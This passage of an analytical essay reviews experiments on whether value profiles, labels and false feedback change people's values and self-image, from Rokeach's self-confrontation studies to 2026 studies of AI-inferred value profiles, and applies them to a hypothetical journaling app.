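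The averages were real, but Rokeach wrote the interpretation to persuade. A student who cares about other people's freedom can still rank equality eleventh because she puts ten other values first, including family security and happiness. She may also think that freedom for everyone already includes equality. Rankings alone don't show whether a student is selfish or has one of these other reasons, but the experimenter mentioned only selfishness.

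### Changes that lasted and changes that did not

In Rokeach's main experiment, a control group only ranked its own values. He retested both groups after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. According to McLellan, the students who had gone through the procedure generally ranked freedom and equality higher at these tests, while the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. For up to 21 months, they were more likely to do things such as join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

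The behaviour is the most impressive result, because joining an organisation takes more commitment than ranking a value higher. But we can't tell which part of the session was responsible. The students had heard a psychologist connect opposition to civil rights with selfishness, and that could have influenced some of them even if they had never ranked their values.

In an earlier experiment, Rokeach gave one group a shorter version that left out the second table, on civil rights. The group still ranked equality higher afterwards, though the rise was somewhat smaller. But after three months, their attitudes towards Black people and equal rights had changed less than the control group's. Evidently, a value can move up someone's list without affecting the opinions it is supposed to guide.

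McLellan also describes a failed attempt by Waddell to adapt the procedure for Black students at a southern university. Waddell hoped they would rank "black value system" higher and "a world at peace" lower. Their rankings differed from the control group's immediately after the session, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suggests that the students had never thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so the message gave them no reason to be dissatisfied. That is plausible, but McLellan acknowledges that researchers in this tradition had not measured how participants saw themselves. Without such measurements, researchers could attribute any success to a match between the message and people's self-image, and any failure to a mismatch.

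### Which parts of the session mattered

McLellan tested whether the procedure needed all its parts. He recruited 300 white students from introductory psychology courses and had them rank their values. Three weeks later he randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the procedure or to a control session. Four weeks after that, 287 of them ranked the values again. To hide his purpose, he told them he had revised the questionnaires in response to their comments.

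| Version | Own ranking | Peers' rankings | Experimenter's interpretation | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure (56 students) | Yes | Yes | Yes | +1.87 | +0.88 |
| Without own ranking (57) | No | Yes | Yes | +0.82 | +1.42 |
| Without interpretation (62) | Yes | Yes | No | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| Without peers' rankings (58) | Yes | No | Yes | +0.28 | −0.20 |

The last two columns show how many places higher each group ranked the value than the 54 students in the control group did, after adjusting for earlier rankings. The control group had also ranked their own values and seen the peer averages, but nobody had drawn their attention to equality or freedom.

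The complete procedure significantly raised both freedom and equality. Without the students' own ranking, the procedure still raised freedom, but its effect on equality was only suggestive. The results of the versions that lacked either the peers' rankings or the interpretation did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

These results are less decisive than they sound. McLellan tested only for rises. In an ordinary two-sided test, which allows for change in either direction, the complete procedure's effect on freedom would not be significant at the usual 5% level. For the version without interpretation, his statistics imply a margin of error of about 1.1 places around the equality figure, so a real effect of one place remains possible. The group given that version also moved freedom up by 1.02 places over the whole seven weeks, according to another table in the dissertation.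 McLellan marks this rise as significant, although the control group also moved freedom up by 0.22 places.

Comparing the complete procedure directly with the version without an interpretation is a better test of whether interpretation matters. The gap is 1.62 places for equality, which would rarely occur by chance, and 0.65 places for freedom, which could easily be due to chance.

Even the largest effect is smaller when measured over the full seven weeks. Students in the complete procedure happened to rank equality about half a place lower on the day of the session than they had three weeks before. They then raised it by 1.52 places, for a net gain of 0.96. The control group lowered it by 0.13, so the two groups' changes differed by roughly one place on a list of 18.

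### A profile with and without commentary

In this experiment, showing people their own ranking was neither necessary nor sufficient to change it. Students who did not rank their values in the session still changed their rankings, but they had ranked the values three weeks earlier and may have roughly remembered the order. Students who saw their ranking without the combination of the other two parts changed it little or not at all.

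An app that displays only "50% caring" most resembles McLellan's control session, except for the peer averages. That group's average rankings of freedom and equality moved by less than a quarter of a place in seven weeks. These averages can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Every student had also ranked the values at least once, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of ranking itself. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a chart alone will shift a whole group of users towards one value.

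Commentary on a profile may not be enough either. In the version without peers' rankings, students were told what their own rankings supposedly revealed about them, and the booklet told each student to look at "what I feel your values should be". But they still ended up close to the control group.

McLellan's explanation is that people doubt their own rankings. Many find it hard to put 18 abstract words in order and suspect that they did it more or less at random, so they can dismiss an unwelcome interpretation. If the peer rankings match what they know of their peers, they become more confident that the words measure something real, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. McLellan did not measure this confidence. A simpler possibility is that the table about civil rights gave students one group to admire and another to avoid resembling.

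On either explanation, an app would have more influence if it combined a comparison with a verdict. It could tell the writer who turned down a promotion, "Most people who are happy at work put achievement above family. You do the opposite, which may be holding you back." A language model can write such a message about any pair of values and fit it to one person's entries. The writer has more reason than Rokeach's students to doubt the profile, because software chose the labels. But the app can quote her own sentences back to her, which Rokeach could not do. These experiments don't show which difference would matter more.

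In the version without interpretation, students wrote down what significance, if any, they saw in the numbers. An app might be less persuasive if it similarly showed a writer her chart and asked what she makes of it. She might still misread the chart, but she would have to draw her own conclusion.

### Weight loss and a television programme

People can change their questionnaire answers to please an experimenter more easily than they can change their weight. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) first found that, compared with people who had failed to lose weight, people who had succeeded tended to value wisdom more than happiness. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to a self-confrontation session based on this finding, a group discussion or no treatment. Over two months, the self-confrontation group lost more weight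 than the others, and the loss lasted for another year.

The discussion group makes this a fairly good test, since attention from researchers and the company of other dieters could not easily explain the difference in weight loss. It is less clear that a change in values caused it. The self-confrontation group came to rank wisdom higher relative to happiness, as the theory predicts, but losing weight might itself have led people to value wisdom more. Each condition had only about 29 people. They presumably already wanted to lose weight, so the result is little evidence on whether a profile could push people towards something they do not want.

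Rokeach also tested the method on television viewers. Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube describe the experiment in their book *The Great American Values Test* (1984). In February 1979, television stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington state showed a half-hour programme of the same name. It told viewers how Americans ranked various values and encouraged them to think again about freedom, equality and a world of beauty. Stations in Yakima did not show it, so residents there served as a comparison. In the following months, people in both places received letters asking for donations to causes related to those three values. Tri-Cities residents who had watched the programme without interruption gave more than people in Yakima.

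This is useful evidence of behaviour outside a university, but viewers chose whether to watch and whether to answer the telephone halfway through. People who already cared about equality may have been more likely to watch a programme about it to the end, and then to send money. With only two areas, local differences are also hard to rule out.

### Effects on values that nobody mentioned

A message about one value can affect others. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009) with 175 students, nine of whom they later excluded for being suspicious. The students ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's four groups. Most then saw invented rankings that the researchers presented as the average for students at their university. The group of values at the top varied between participants.

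Participants read a flattering explanation of what the top values showed about the people who held them, and wrote their own. They then ranked 16 new values, again four from each group. Someone who had read about loyalty and helpfulness, for example, now had to place honesty and forgiveness. These are the average changes, in places:

| Group of values at the top of the invented ranking | Change in that group | Change in the opposed group |
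|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | Self-enhancement, −2.60 |
| Self-enhancement | +2.33 | Self-transcendence, −2.49 |
| Openness to change | +2.40 | Conservation, −1.76 |
| Conservation | +2.74 | Openness to change, −2.17 |

The other two groups of values hardly moved in any condition. Participants who had only done a memory exercise barely changed either.

Some of the decline comes from ranking itself, because one value can rise only if another falls. But participants could have lowered any of the other values, and almost all of the losses were in the opposed group. If an app praised our journal writer's independence, she might similarly begin to rank respect for tradition lower, even though the app had never criticised Sunday dinners. But if she rated each value separately, she could raise one without lowering the other, and we can't tell from this experiment whether she would.

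McLellan could not say whether information about peers had to be correct to have an effect. Maio and colleagues got large effects with invented averages of students' rankings, so an app's comparison figures could influence people even if they were wrong.

Maio's participants moved towards the supposed average, whereas students in Rokeach's procedure were told that the average was selfish and ranked equality higher, closer to where the activists ranked it. Conformity to the majority therefore can't explain both sets of results. In both cases an authority had described one group as more admirable, which may matter more than how most people rank their values.

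Maio's team measured values only minutes after the message. They also report four experiments in which people merely worked with words related to certain values. Achievement words, for instance, improved performance on a puzzle and made people less helpful to the experimenter, while benevolence words had the opposite effects. If these results hold up, even a label shown without any interpretation could affect what someone does next. But other researchers have struggled to reproduce many such priming effects, and these experiments do not show that anyone's values changed.

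### Did people change, or only their answers?

A student who has heard that ranking equality low looks selfish has an obvious reason to rank it higher next time, whether or not she has changed her mind. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants respond to what they think the researcher wants. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a master's thesis, examines a closely related explanation, that participants worry about how they appear to a psychologist. It records Rokeach's view that no theory other than self-dissatisfaction was likely to account for his results, but evaluation apprehension is still a serious rival explanation.

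Waddell's experiment fits this rival explanation well, since the effect was present immediately and absent three weeks later. McLellan's results fit it less well, because the students who heard what their values should be, but saw no peer rankings, were under plenty of pressure to comply and didn't. The weight loss and the NAACP memberships also count against the idea that people were only adjusting their answers. A desire for approval could still explain them, but it would have to be strong enough to affect people's lives for months.

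It is also unclear whether self-confrontation differs from ordinary persuasion. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change* (1972), Hollen gave students a message arguing that "a world of beauty" deserved a higher rank. They raised it, and the change lasted at least a month in a subgroup he retested. McLellan replies that the message also told students how their peers ranked beauty, and so led them to confront themselves. But if self-confrontation can include an openly persuasive message, it is hard to say what a non-persuasive version would be.

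*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory. Nearly all reported significant changes in values, usually small to medium. Samples ranged from four to 276 people, most of them students. The largest effects came from a study of four people who lived in a simulated space station for 180 days. With samples this small, some experiments should fail by chance even if the methods work, so the scarcity of failures suggests that researchers left some unpublished. Russo and colleagues also raise the possibility of publication bias.

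The reviewers found evidence on lasting change in only two of the studies. In one, students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling a time when they had helped someone and writing an essay in favour of kindness. The values they had written about were still higher four weeks later. In the other, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved various goals. After three months, the increase had persisted for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. The reviewers suspect that Japanese politics at the time helped keep the last two high.

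Neither study told participants how they ranked their values. In three other experiments in the review, people who merely wrote down why certain values were or were not important to them came to rate those values differently. A journaling prompt such as "Why does family matter to you?" might therefore change a user's values even if no software labelled the answer. To show that labels have an effect, a test would have to find that an app with labels changes values more than an identical app that only asks the questions.

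The review lists only one self-confrontation experiment, Maio's, because it leaves out work from before 1992. Rokeach and his students worked decades before preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before collecting data. No one has yet run a large preregistered replication of his procedure, which might find the same effect or a much smaller one. Researchers could not reuse his tables as they are, because the political meaning of freedom and equality has changed so much since the 1970s.

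### How stable values are anyway

Rokeach's results fit poorly with the usual view that adults' values change little. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, compare values to deeply rooted assumptions through which people interpret events. People remember what fits these assumptions and reinterpret what does not, so a single challenge usually has a temporary effect. A lasting change normally requires repeated, similar challenges, although one event may be enough if it makes someone think hard and connect the value with many parts of their life.

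On this account, Rokeach's students would have needed an unusually thought-provoking session, or reminders afterwards, for the effect to last. Arguments about civil rights, which were common on American campuses at the time, could have served as reminders. An app can provide its own by returning to the same value every evening. In theory, this makes lasting influence more likely than after a single session, but Bardi and Goodwin have not tested their theory on anything like an app.

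Long-running surveys show that people's values change slowly without any intervention. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and used a 26-year survey of 19,566 people from the general population. All four groups of values kept changing until about age 40. On average, concern for others and attachment to security and tradition increased with age, while concern for status and success declined. They also cite a 12-year Dutch study that found change in every generation, with more among younger people.

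These surveys are consistent with the experiments. Values can stay fairly stable in ordinary life because few people face a sustained effort to change them. The surveys also show the direction in which values tend to drift. A woman who starts using an app at 28 may well see "caring" rise and "achievement" fall over the next ten years, but the same would probably have happened with a paper journal.

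## Experiments that tell people what kind of person they are

Rokeach's students had at least ranked the values themselves. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run many experiments in which people received descriptions of themselves they had no part in writing, including some the researchers had made up. People accepted many of them. It is harder to say how much the descriptions changed people, because most of the experiments measured the effect within the same session.

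### Adverts that imply a label

If a woman sees an advert for hiking boots and believes that an advertiser chose it because of what she has been reading online, she may conclude that she looks like an outdoor type, even though the advert itself contains no information about her. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) call this an implied social label, meaning a message about what kind of person someone is, conveyed by what a system selects to show them.

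Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of four studies by the same researchers. In it, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advert, for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertiser had targeted them based on their browsing, told others that it had used details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say that the advert suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more willing to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students in the age and gender group were no more willing to buy the coupon than those given no explanation.

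Since the adverts were identical, the difference must come from what the students believed about them. The researchers think this belief changed how the students saw themselves. But a student could also have reasoned that a restaurant chosen for her would probably suit her, and wanted the coupon without feeling any more sophisticated.

Another experiment is better evidence of a changed self-image. People who thought their own behaviour had prompted an advert for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as "greener" afterwards. Ohio State University reports that they were also more likely to donate to an environmental charity. In their own article in The Conversation, the researchers say only that these people were more interested in donating, which is a weaker result.

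The label also had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities, and Summers and colleagues conclude that the targeting must be at least moderately accurate. By this standard, "caring" could well affect our journal writer, because it is believable and the app took it from her own words.

*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) tested less welcome labels than "sophisticated" or "green", such as those implied by adverts for weight-loss products or wrinkle creams. The experiment had 120 participants in five groups and found some evidence that an unflattering personalised advert can temporarily change someone's self-image. Petro expected the adverts to do this by making people feel observed, but the data did not support that explanation. Participants' self-esteem made no detectable difference. With about 24 people in each group,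 though, the experiment could easily have missed real effects.

People sometimes supply the reasons that make a label seem plausible. Petro cites interviews in which people looked at the interests that advertising systems had inferred about them. Many who found a wrong one looked for something they might have done to cause it, instead of concluding that the system had made a mistake. Feeds can have a similar effect. Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal (2025) discuss "platformed diagnosis", in which people see recommended content about a condition and come to diagnose themselves with it. A journal writer who gets a third prompt about perfectionism might well wonder what she wrote to cause it.

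### Altered answers that people defend as their own

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly change people's answers and show them the altered versions as their own. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and researchers sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

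*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that did this with political opinions. People recruited on the campus of Lund University in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to disagree. All participants had to state the position shown, and half also had to explain it. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

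People accepted 51.6% of the altered answers in the first experiment, which had 140 participants, and 49.6% in the second, which had 232. About three in ten accepted both of their altered answers, and about as many corrected both. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how many points their opinions had moved towards the altered answer on a 100-point scale. The figures are sums of estimates from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

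| What happened to the false answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, no explanation asked for | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, explanation asked for | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted without explaining | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |

These numbers exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers could not randomly decide who would accept a false answer. In the first experiment, people had rated their confidence at 56 out of 100 for opinions where they later accepted the false answer, and at 70 where they corrected it. Opinions held with little confidence may drift more even without a false answer. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the software picked at random which to alter. On that comparison, a single false answer about a current political issue still moved opinions by about 13 points within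 minutes and 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and 7 points in the second.

The same problem weakens the finding about explanations. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so those who still accepted an altered answer may have had especially weak opinions. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about three points to the initial shift, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. Among people who accepted and explained an altered answer, those who talked for longer did not shift more.

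In an earlier study with faces, false feedback changed people's preferences shortly afterwards but not a week later, so the effect may last longer for opinions that people can give reasons for. Strandberg told Dolan (2018), in *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time*, that researchers still needed to study longer periods and the effect of hearing other arguments.

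A journaling app can produce false answers by accident. If its chart wrongly shows that our writer cared mostly about achievement in March, she has to remember March well enough to disagree. If she then answers a follow-up prompt such as "Why does achievement matter so much to you?", she will be defending the mistake. She can reread her entries, which Strandberg's participants could not do with their original answers. But they were shown the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Labelling software more often confuses neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, and she could easily miss an error like that.

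### Being told how one feels

People have more direct evidence about their present feelings than about their values, so one might expect them to resist a machine that contradicts them. Hollis and colleagues tested this in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) with 64 people and a sensor for electrodermal activity, the increase in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. The system presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation.

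The interpretation significantly influenced which emotions people thought they were having. Participants described how they had tried to test the system, yet they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively.

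Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as stress, so either label could have seemed reasonable to someone who felt keyed up. The experiment therefore shows that a label can settle how someone interprets an ambiguous feeling, but does not show that it can change a clear one. A journaling app has no sensor and works only from what the user chose to write, so she should find it harder to believe that the app has detected something she doesn't know. A company could still encourage that belief by promising to reveal "hidden patterns".

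### Why vague descriptions feel accurate

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. In the best-known demonstration, in 1948, psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then gave each one what he said was an individual reading. The students rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5 on average, although they had all received the same text, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book.

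Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran an experiment of this kind with AI. Their 238 participants filled in fictitious astrology and personality assessments, played a simulated investment game, and then read three predictions about how they would behave as investors. The researchers had made up all three and credited them to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants received positive predictions and half negative ones.

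The reference group in the researchers' statistical model was women with a bachelor's degree who had received positive predictions. The model put their validity rating for the AI prediction at 5.10 out of 7. The astrology prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality prediction scored about the same as the AI one. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, which puts a negative AI prediction just below the middle of the scale. People who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the AI one, and there was no clear sign that more analytical thinkers were less likely to believe the predictions. Nobody received a genuine prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found an accurate one more convincing.

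It does show why a user's feeling that a label fits is weak evidence that the label is good. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95% of people would agree with a value profile based on their own journal and 85% would agree with one based on a stranger's. If a profile is equally likely to be either, a user's agreement raises the chance that it is based on her own journal from 50% to only 53%, while her disagreement lowers it to 25%. Disagreement is therefore much more informative, and a company that counts only how many users say "That's so me" misses it.

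The label "caring" probably benefits from this effect, because almost everyone cares for somebody and would like others to think so. More people would object to a label such as "values obedience", even if it were right. Likewise, people's approval of an AI-made value profile may not show that it is accurate. A more demanding test is to show someone several profiles and ask her to pick out her own.

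### How people resist labels

Brotzeller's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback*, reviews research on self-verification, the motive to confirm what one already believes about oneself. People with this motive look for feedback that matches their self-image, even if it is unflattering, because it makes the world seem more predictable. When feedback doesn't match, they can doubt the source or plan to behave differently so that the next result fits, rather than change their minds. A writer who thinks of herself as selfish might therefore dismiss the label "caring", even though it is flattering, because it doesn't match her self-image.

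In Brotzeller's own studies, people's self-image changed more when feedback was further from what they had believed, whereas in the advertising research, Summers and colleagues found no effect when a label was too far off. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. Brotzeller's participants mostly received results from tasks they had just done, and had little independent evidence of how well they had done. Someone who never goes hiking, by contrast, already knows that she doesn't hike. For the same reason, a label would probably sway our writer more about whether she stayed for love or duty than about whether the job sounded dull.

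Even a detailed false claim about someone's own past convinces only some people. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it.

People may also push back because a label feels like pressure, which psychologists call reactance. The evidence is indirect. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of adverts for plasters. The average rating was 6.24 out of 9 when participants were told that the advertiser was targeting only Black customers, and 6.99 when they were told that the adverts were for everyone. People were more receptive when an advertiser gave a reason for targeting a group. These ratings show irritation at being treated as a member of a category, but they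 don't show that anyone's self-image moved away from the label.

People also have to notice an influence to resist it. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 people rate themselves on 20 personality traits before and after chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half chatted about personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The model hardly ever mentioned the traits. The researchers also had the model rate itself on the same traits and compared its ratings with the participants'.

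After a personal conversation, the average gap between a person's rating and the model's fell from 20.9 to 19.2 points on a 100-point scale. Participants' ratings also became slightly more like one another's. After an impersonal conversation, the change in the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 46 people who had talked about personal topics, 33 said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

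A shift of less than two points is small, and Li and colleagues regard it as temporary. The model's personality may not have caused it. GPT-4o probably rated itself highly on pleasant traits. If so, people who felt better about themselves after a friendly chat would also have moved closer to its ratings. The result still matters for studies of whether an app's labels affect its users. If the app also chats with users, its manner could change how they describe themselves even without labels, so the comparison group would need the same chat.

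### Which labels stick

The experiments suggest that people are more likely to take on a label when it is plausible, seems to come from their own behaviour, flatters them, and gives them something to explain or think about in their own words. The evidence for flattery is the least clear, because people can find a compliment easier to believe and still change their self-image more after criticism. Lee and colleagues found that people believed positive predictions more readily. Brotzeller notes that most earlier studies found larger changes in self-image after feedback that was better than people expected, but in her own four studies on this question, with 1,438 people in total, negative feedback had the larger effect.

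Brotzeller provides stronger evidence than the choice blindness studies that thinking about a label increases its effect. In an experiment with 1,149 people, she encouraged some to reflect on the feedback they had received and distracted others with a demanding task. The self-image of those who reflected changed more. She assigned people to the two groups at random, so this comparison avoids the problem with Strandberg's accepted answers. Labels may therefore be unusually effective in journaling, which consists largely of reflection.

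| Condition | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The label is plausible | Fairly well for interests that people know they have or lack. Less clear for abilities, where surprising feedback can have more effect |
| It seems to come from the person's own behaviour | Well in experiments with identical adverts, but mostly from one research team and over short periods |
| It flatters the person | Inconsistently. Praise is easier to believe, but studies disagree about whether it changes people more |
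| The person reflects on it | Well, from a large randomised experiment on short-term change |
| The person explains it aloud | Only suggestively. The effect appears among people who had already accepted a false answer |

None of the experiments varied all of these conditions together, so nobody knows how the conditions combine. A plausible, unflattering label that someone wrote about in their journal for a week might have more effect than a compliment they read once and forgot.

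### Older labelling studies and the urge to please

The idea that labels change behaviour is much older than targeted advertising. The Conversation mentions a 1973 study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable" after the first donation. Like Rokeach's experiments, the study seems to have had no large preregistered replication.

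In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that Americans were more likely to vote after a survey asked them about being "a voter" instead of about voting. Alan Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger field experiment in 2016, though the two teams disagree about whether that experiment was a fair test. The wording invited people to take on an identity rather than telling them they already had one, so the dispute is only indirectly relevant to labels like "charitable".

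Demand effects are also a risk here, because someone who rates herself, receives feedback and then sees the same questions again can probably guess what the study is about. Brotzeller tested this in two experiments with 957 people. In one, she told some participants that the researchers expected feedback to change their self-ratings, told others that the researchers expected no change, and gave the rest no hypothesis. In the other, she varied whether the researchers supposedly expected more surprising feedback to cause larger changes. She concluded that the desire to please or defy the researcher mattered under some conditions but could not explain the changes in general.

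That is reassuring about her own method, in which people receive feedback on a task, but less so about the advertising studies. Telling someone that an advert reflects their browsing strongly hints at how they are supposed to see themselves.

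## Studies of people shown an AI-made profile of their values

In the experiments described so far, the feedback was either invented or came from a list that people had ranked themselves. Two 2026 studies come much closer to a journaling app. In both, an AI model read what people had written in ordinary conversations, inferred their values using the categories in Schwartz's list, and showed them the result. Neither study had a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how people react to such a profile than of how it affects them.

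### A month of chatting with Day

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and acted as a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on topics from rodeos to exam stress. They also filled in a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with three questions for each of his nineteen values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered the same questions as if it were that person, giving a reason for each answer. Finally, in a two-hour interview, participants saw the AI's profile of their values. The researchers call this procedure the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

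The model gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Answers can come within one point fairly often without any information about the participant. Two people answering at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time, and a program that always answers 4 would be within a point of everyone who answers 3, 4 or 5.

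The model came within a point 75% of the time on questions about forming one's own opinions, which Schwartz calls self-direction of thought. But it scored only 0.01 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Presumably most participants said they value thinking for themselves, and the model gave nearly everyone a high score too. A chart like this can look right to each person who sees it without distinguishing one person from another. The model's highest scores on the agreement measure were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement.

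It also tended to put self-direction too high and tradition and power too low compared with the questionnaires. Yun and colleagues think this bias probably came from its training data. The models in Chetvergov and colleagues' Russian test had a similar bias towards openness to change and away from conservation. A tool with this bias would tend to present our journal writer's refusal of the promotion as an independent choice and miss that Sunday dinners are a family tradition.

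### Choosing between two charts

Participants compared the chart from their own questionnaire with the chart from the AI's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. If everyone had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate with so few people. Participants may also have favoured the questionnaire chart because they remembered their answers.

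The five who chose the AI's chart didn't necessarily think it understood them better than they understood themselves. One had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more boldly next time. A third thought the AI had done best on the questions where his own answer would have been "it depends".

An earlier part of the interview gives some idea of how much the Barnum effect might have contributed to people's approval. Participants rated unlabelled answers that AI "personas" had written on their behalf to questions such as what the wealthy owe society. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), the average ratings were:

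| What the persona had to go on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random value scores | 51% |
| The opposite of what the chats suggested | 35% |

People evidently did not accept just anything, but the chat persona also copied their writing style, and several participants commented on how well it matched their tone. The questionnaire persona, which could not copy anyone's style, did nearly as well, but it used values people had reported themselves. So the ratings are only weak evidence that people would recognise the values an AI had inferred.

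After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, though some may have thought so before it started. Only seven agreed that AI can have human values. The largest change Yun and colleagues measured was in how helpful people thought chatbots were for understanding their own thoughts and feelings. Being impressed by the technology did not make participants trust the businesses that might use it, as 17 were worried about companies making value profiles.

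### When the model's reasons changed someone's mind

Participants could read the model's reason for each of its 57 answers. These are some cases where it disagreed with them by three points:

| "It is important to them…" | Own answer | Model's answer | What the model relied on | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that their country is secure and stable | 5 | 2 | The subject had never come up | He decided the model was right |
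| to care for nature | 5 | 2 | Little sign of it in her chats | She said she cared but did little about it |
| to be wealthy | 5 | 2 | He had mentioned a cheap kebab | He thought the link was forced |
| to have the power to make people do what they want | 2 | 5 | He enjoyed provoking the chatbot | He said he was only curious |
| that no one should ever shame them | 3 | 6 | She had called herself embarrassed to exist | She said she didn't much care what others thought |

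The case in the first row is the most worrying. The model had no evidence of the participant's views on national security, and its explanation effectively showed this. He still gave up his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But people can want their country to be stable without ever mentioning it to a chatbot, especially if it has always been stable.

The woman in the second row responded more usefully. She still said that nature matters to her but added that she rarely acts on it, a distinction the questionnaire had not asked her to make. Two other participants found they had misunderstood questions. One said she would have answered as the model did if she had understood what "power over resources" meant. A different answer would have changed her questionnaire score, but not necessarily how she saw herself.

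The model wrote its reasons in the first person, in a voice similar to the participant's. On the question about shame, it began with "Oh my god, yeah. That's so me." This resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended altered answers that they took for their own. Here people knew that a machine had written the text, which should make it easier to reject. But a first-person explanation also saves readers from having to put the case into their own words. Nobody has tested whether "I avoid conflict" persuades people more than "You seem to avoid conflict".

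Yun and colleagues recommend that such tools show the reasons for and against an inference, say how uncertain it is and link to the messages behind it. They also warn that a profile made during a time of exam stress or social anxiety can make a passing state look like a permanent trait. Both points would be useful in designing a journaling app, where people may write most when something is wrong.

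### A separate profile for each relationship

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used people's existing conversations with each other. Eighteen participants uploaded 79 chat logs from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. The software made a separate profile for each of a person's relationships, so that someone could see, for example, that she showed more conformity with her mother than with her friends. The researchers call these "demonstrated values" and don't claim that any one profile is the real person.

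The software starts a new conversation whenever there is a gap of more than two hours between messages. A language model, Gemma 3, then rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's ten values. It also gives the conversation an insight score from 0 to 100, for how much it reveals about the person's values in general, and gives each rating a confidence score from 0 to 100. The weight of a rating is:

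weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × confidence ÷ 100

Suppose our journal writer sends her mother two messages a day apart, and each counts as a conversation. The scores here are invented:

| | "I turned down the promotion so we can keep our Sunday dinners" | "Can't drive you Thursday, get a taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence rating | 5 | 2 |
| Insight | 90 | 20 |
| Confidence | 80 | 50 |
| Weight | 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.736 | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 |

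Her benevolence score with her mother is the weighted average, (5 × 0.736 + 2 × 0.18) ÷ (0.736 + 0.18), or 4.4. A plain average would be 3.5. The formula favours big declarations over small practical exchanges, though the taxi may be just as good a guide to how she treats her mother. Koo and colleagues chose the 0.8 partly because pilot participants felt that the profiles matched their own view of each relationship. That is a sensible way to design a product, but it also means they tuned the software to produce results people would agree with.

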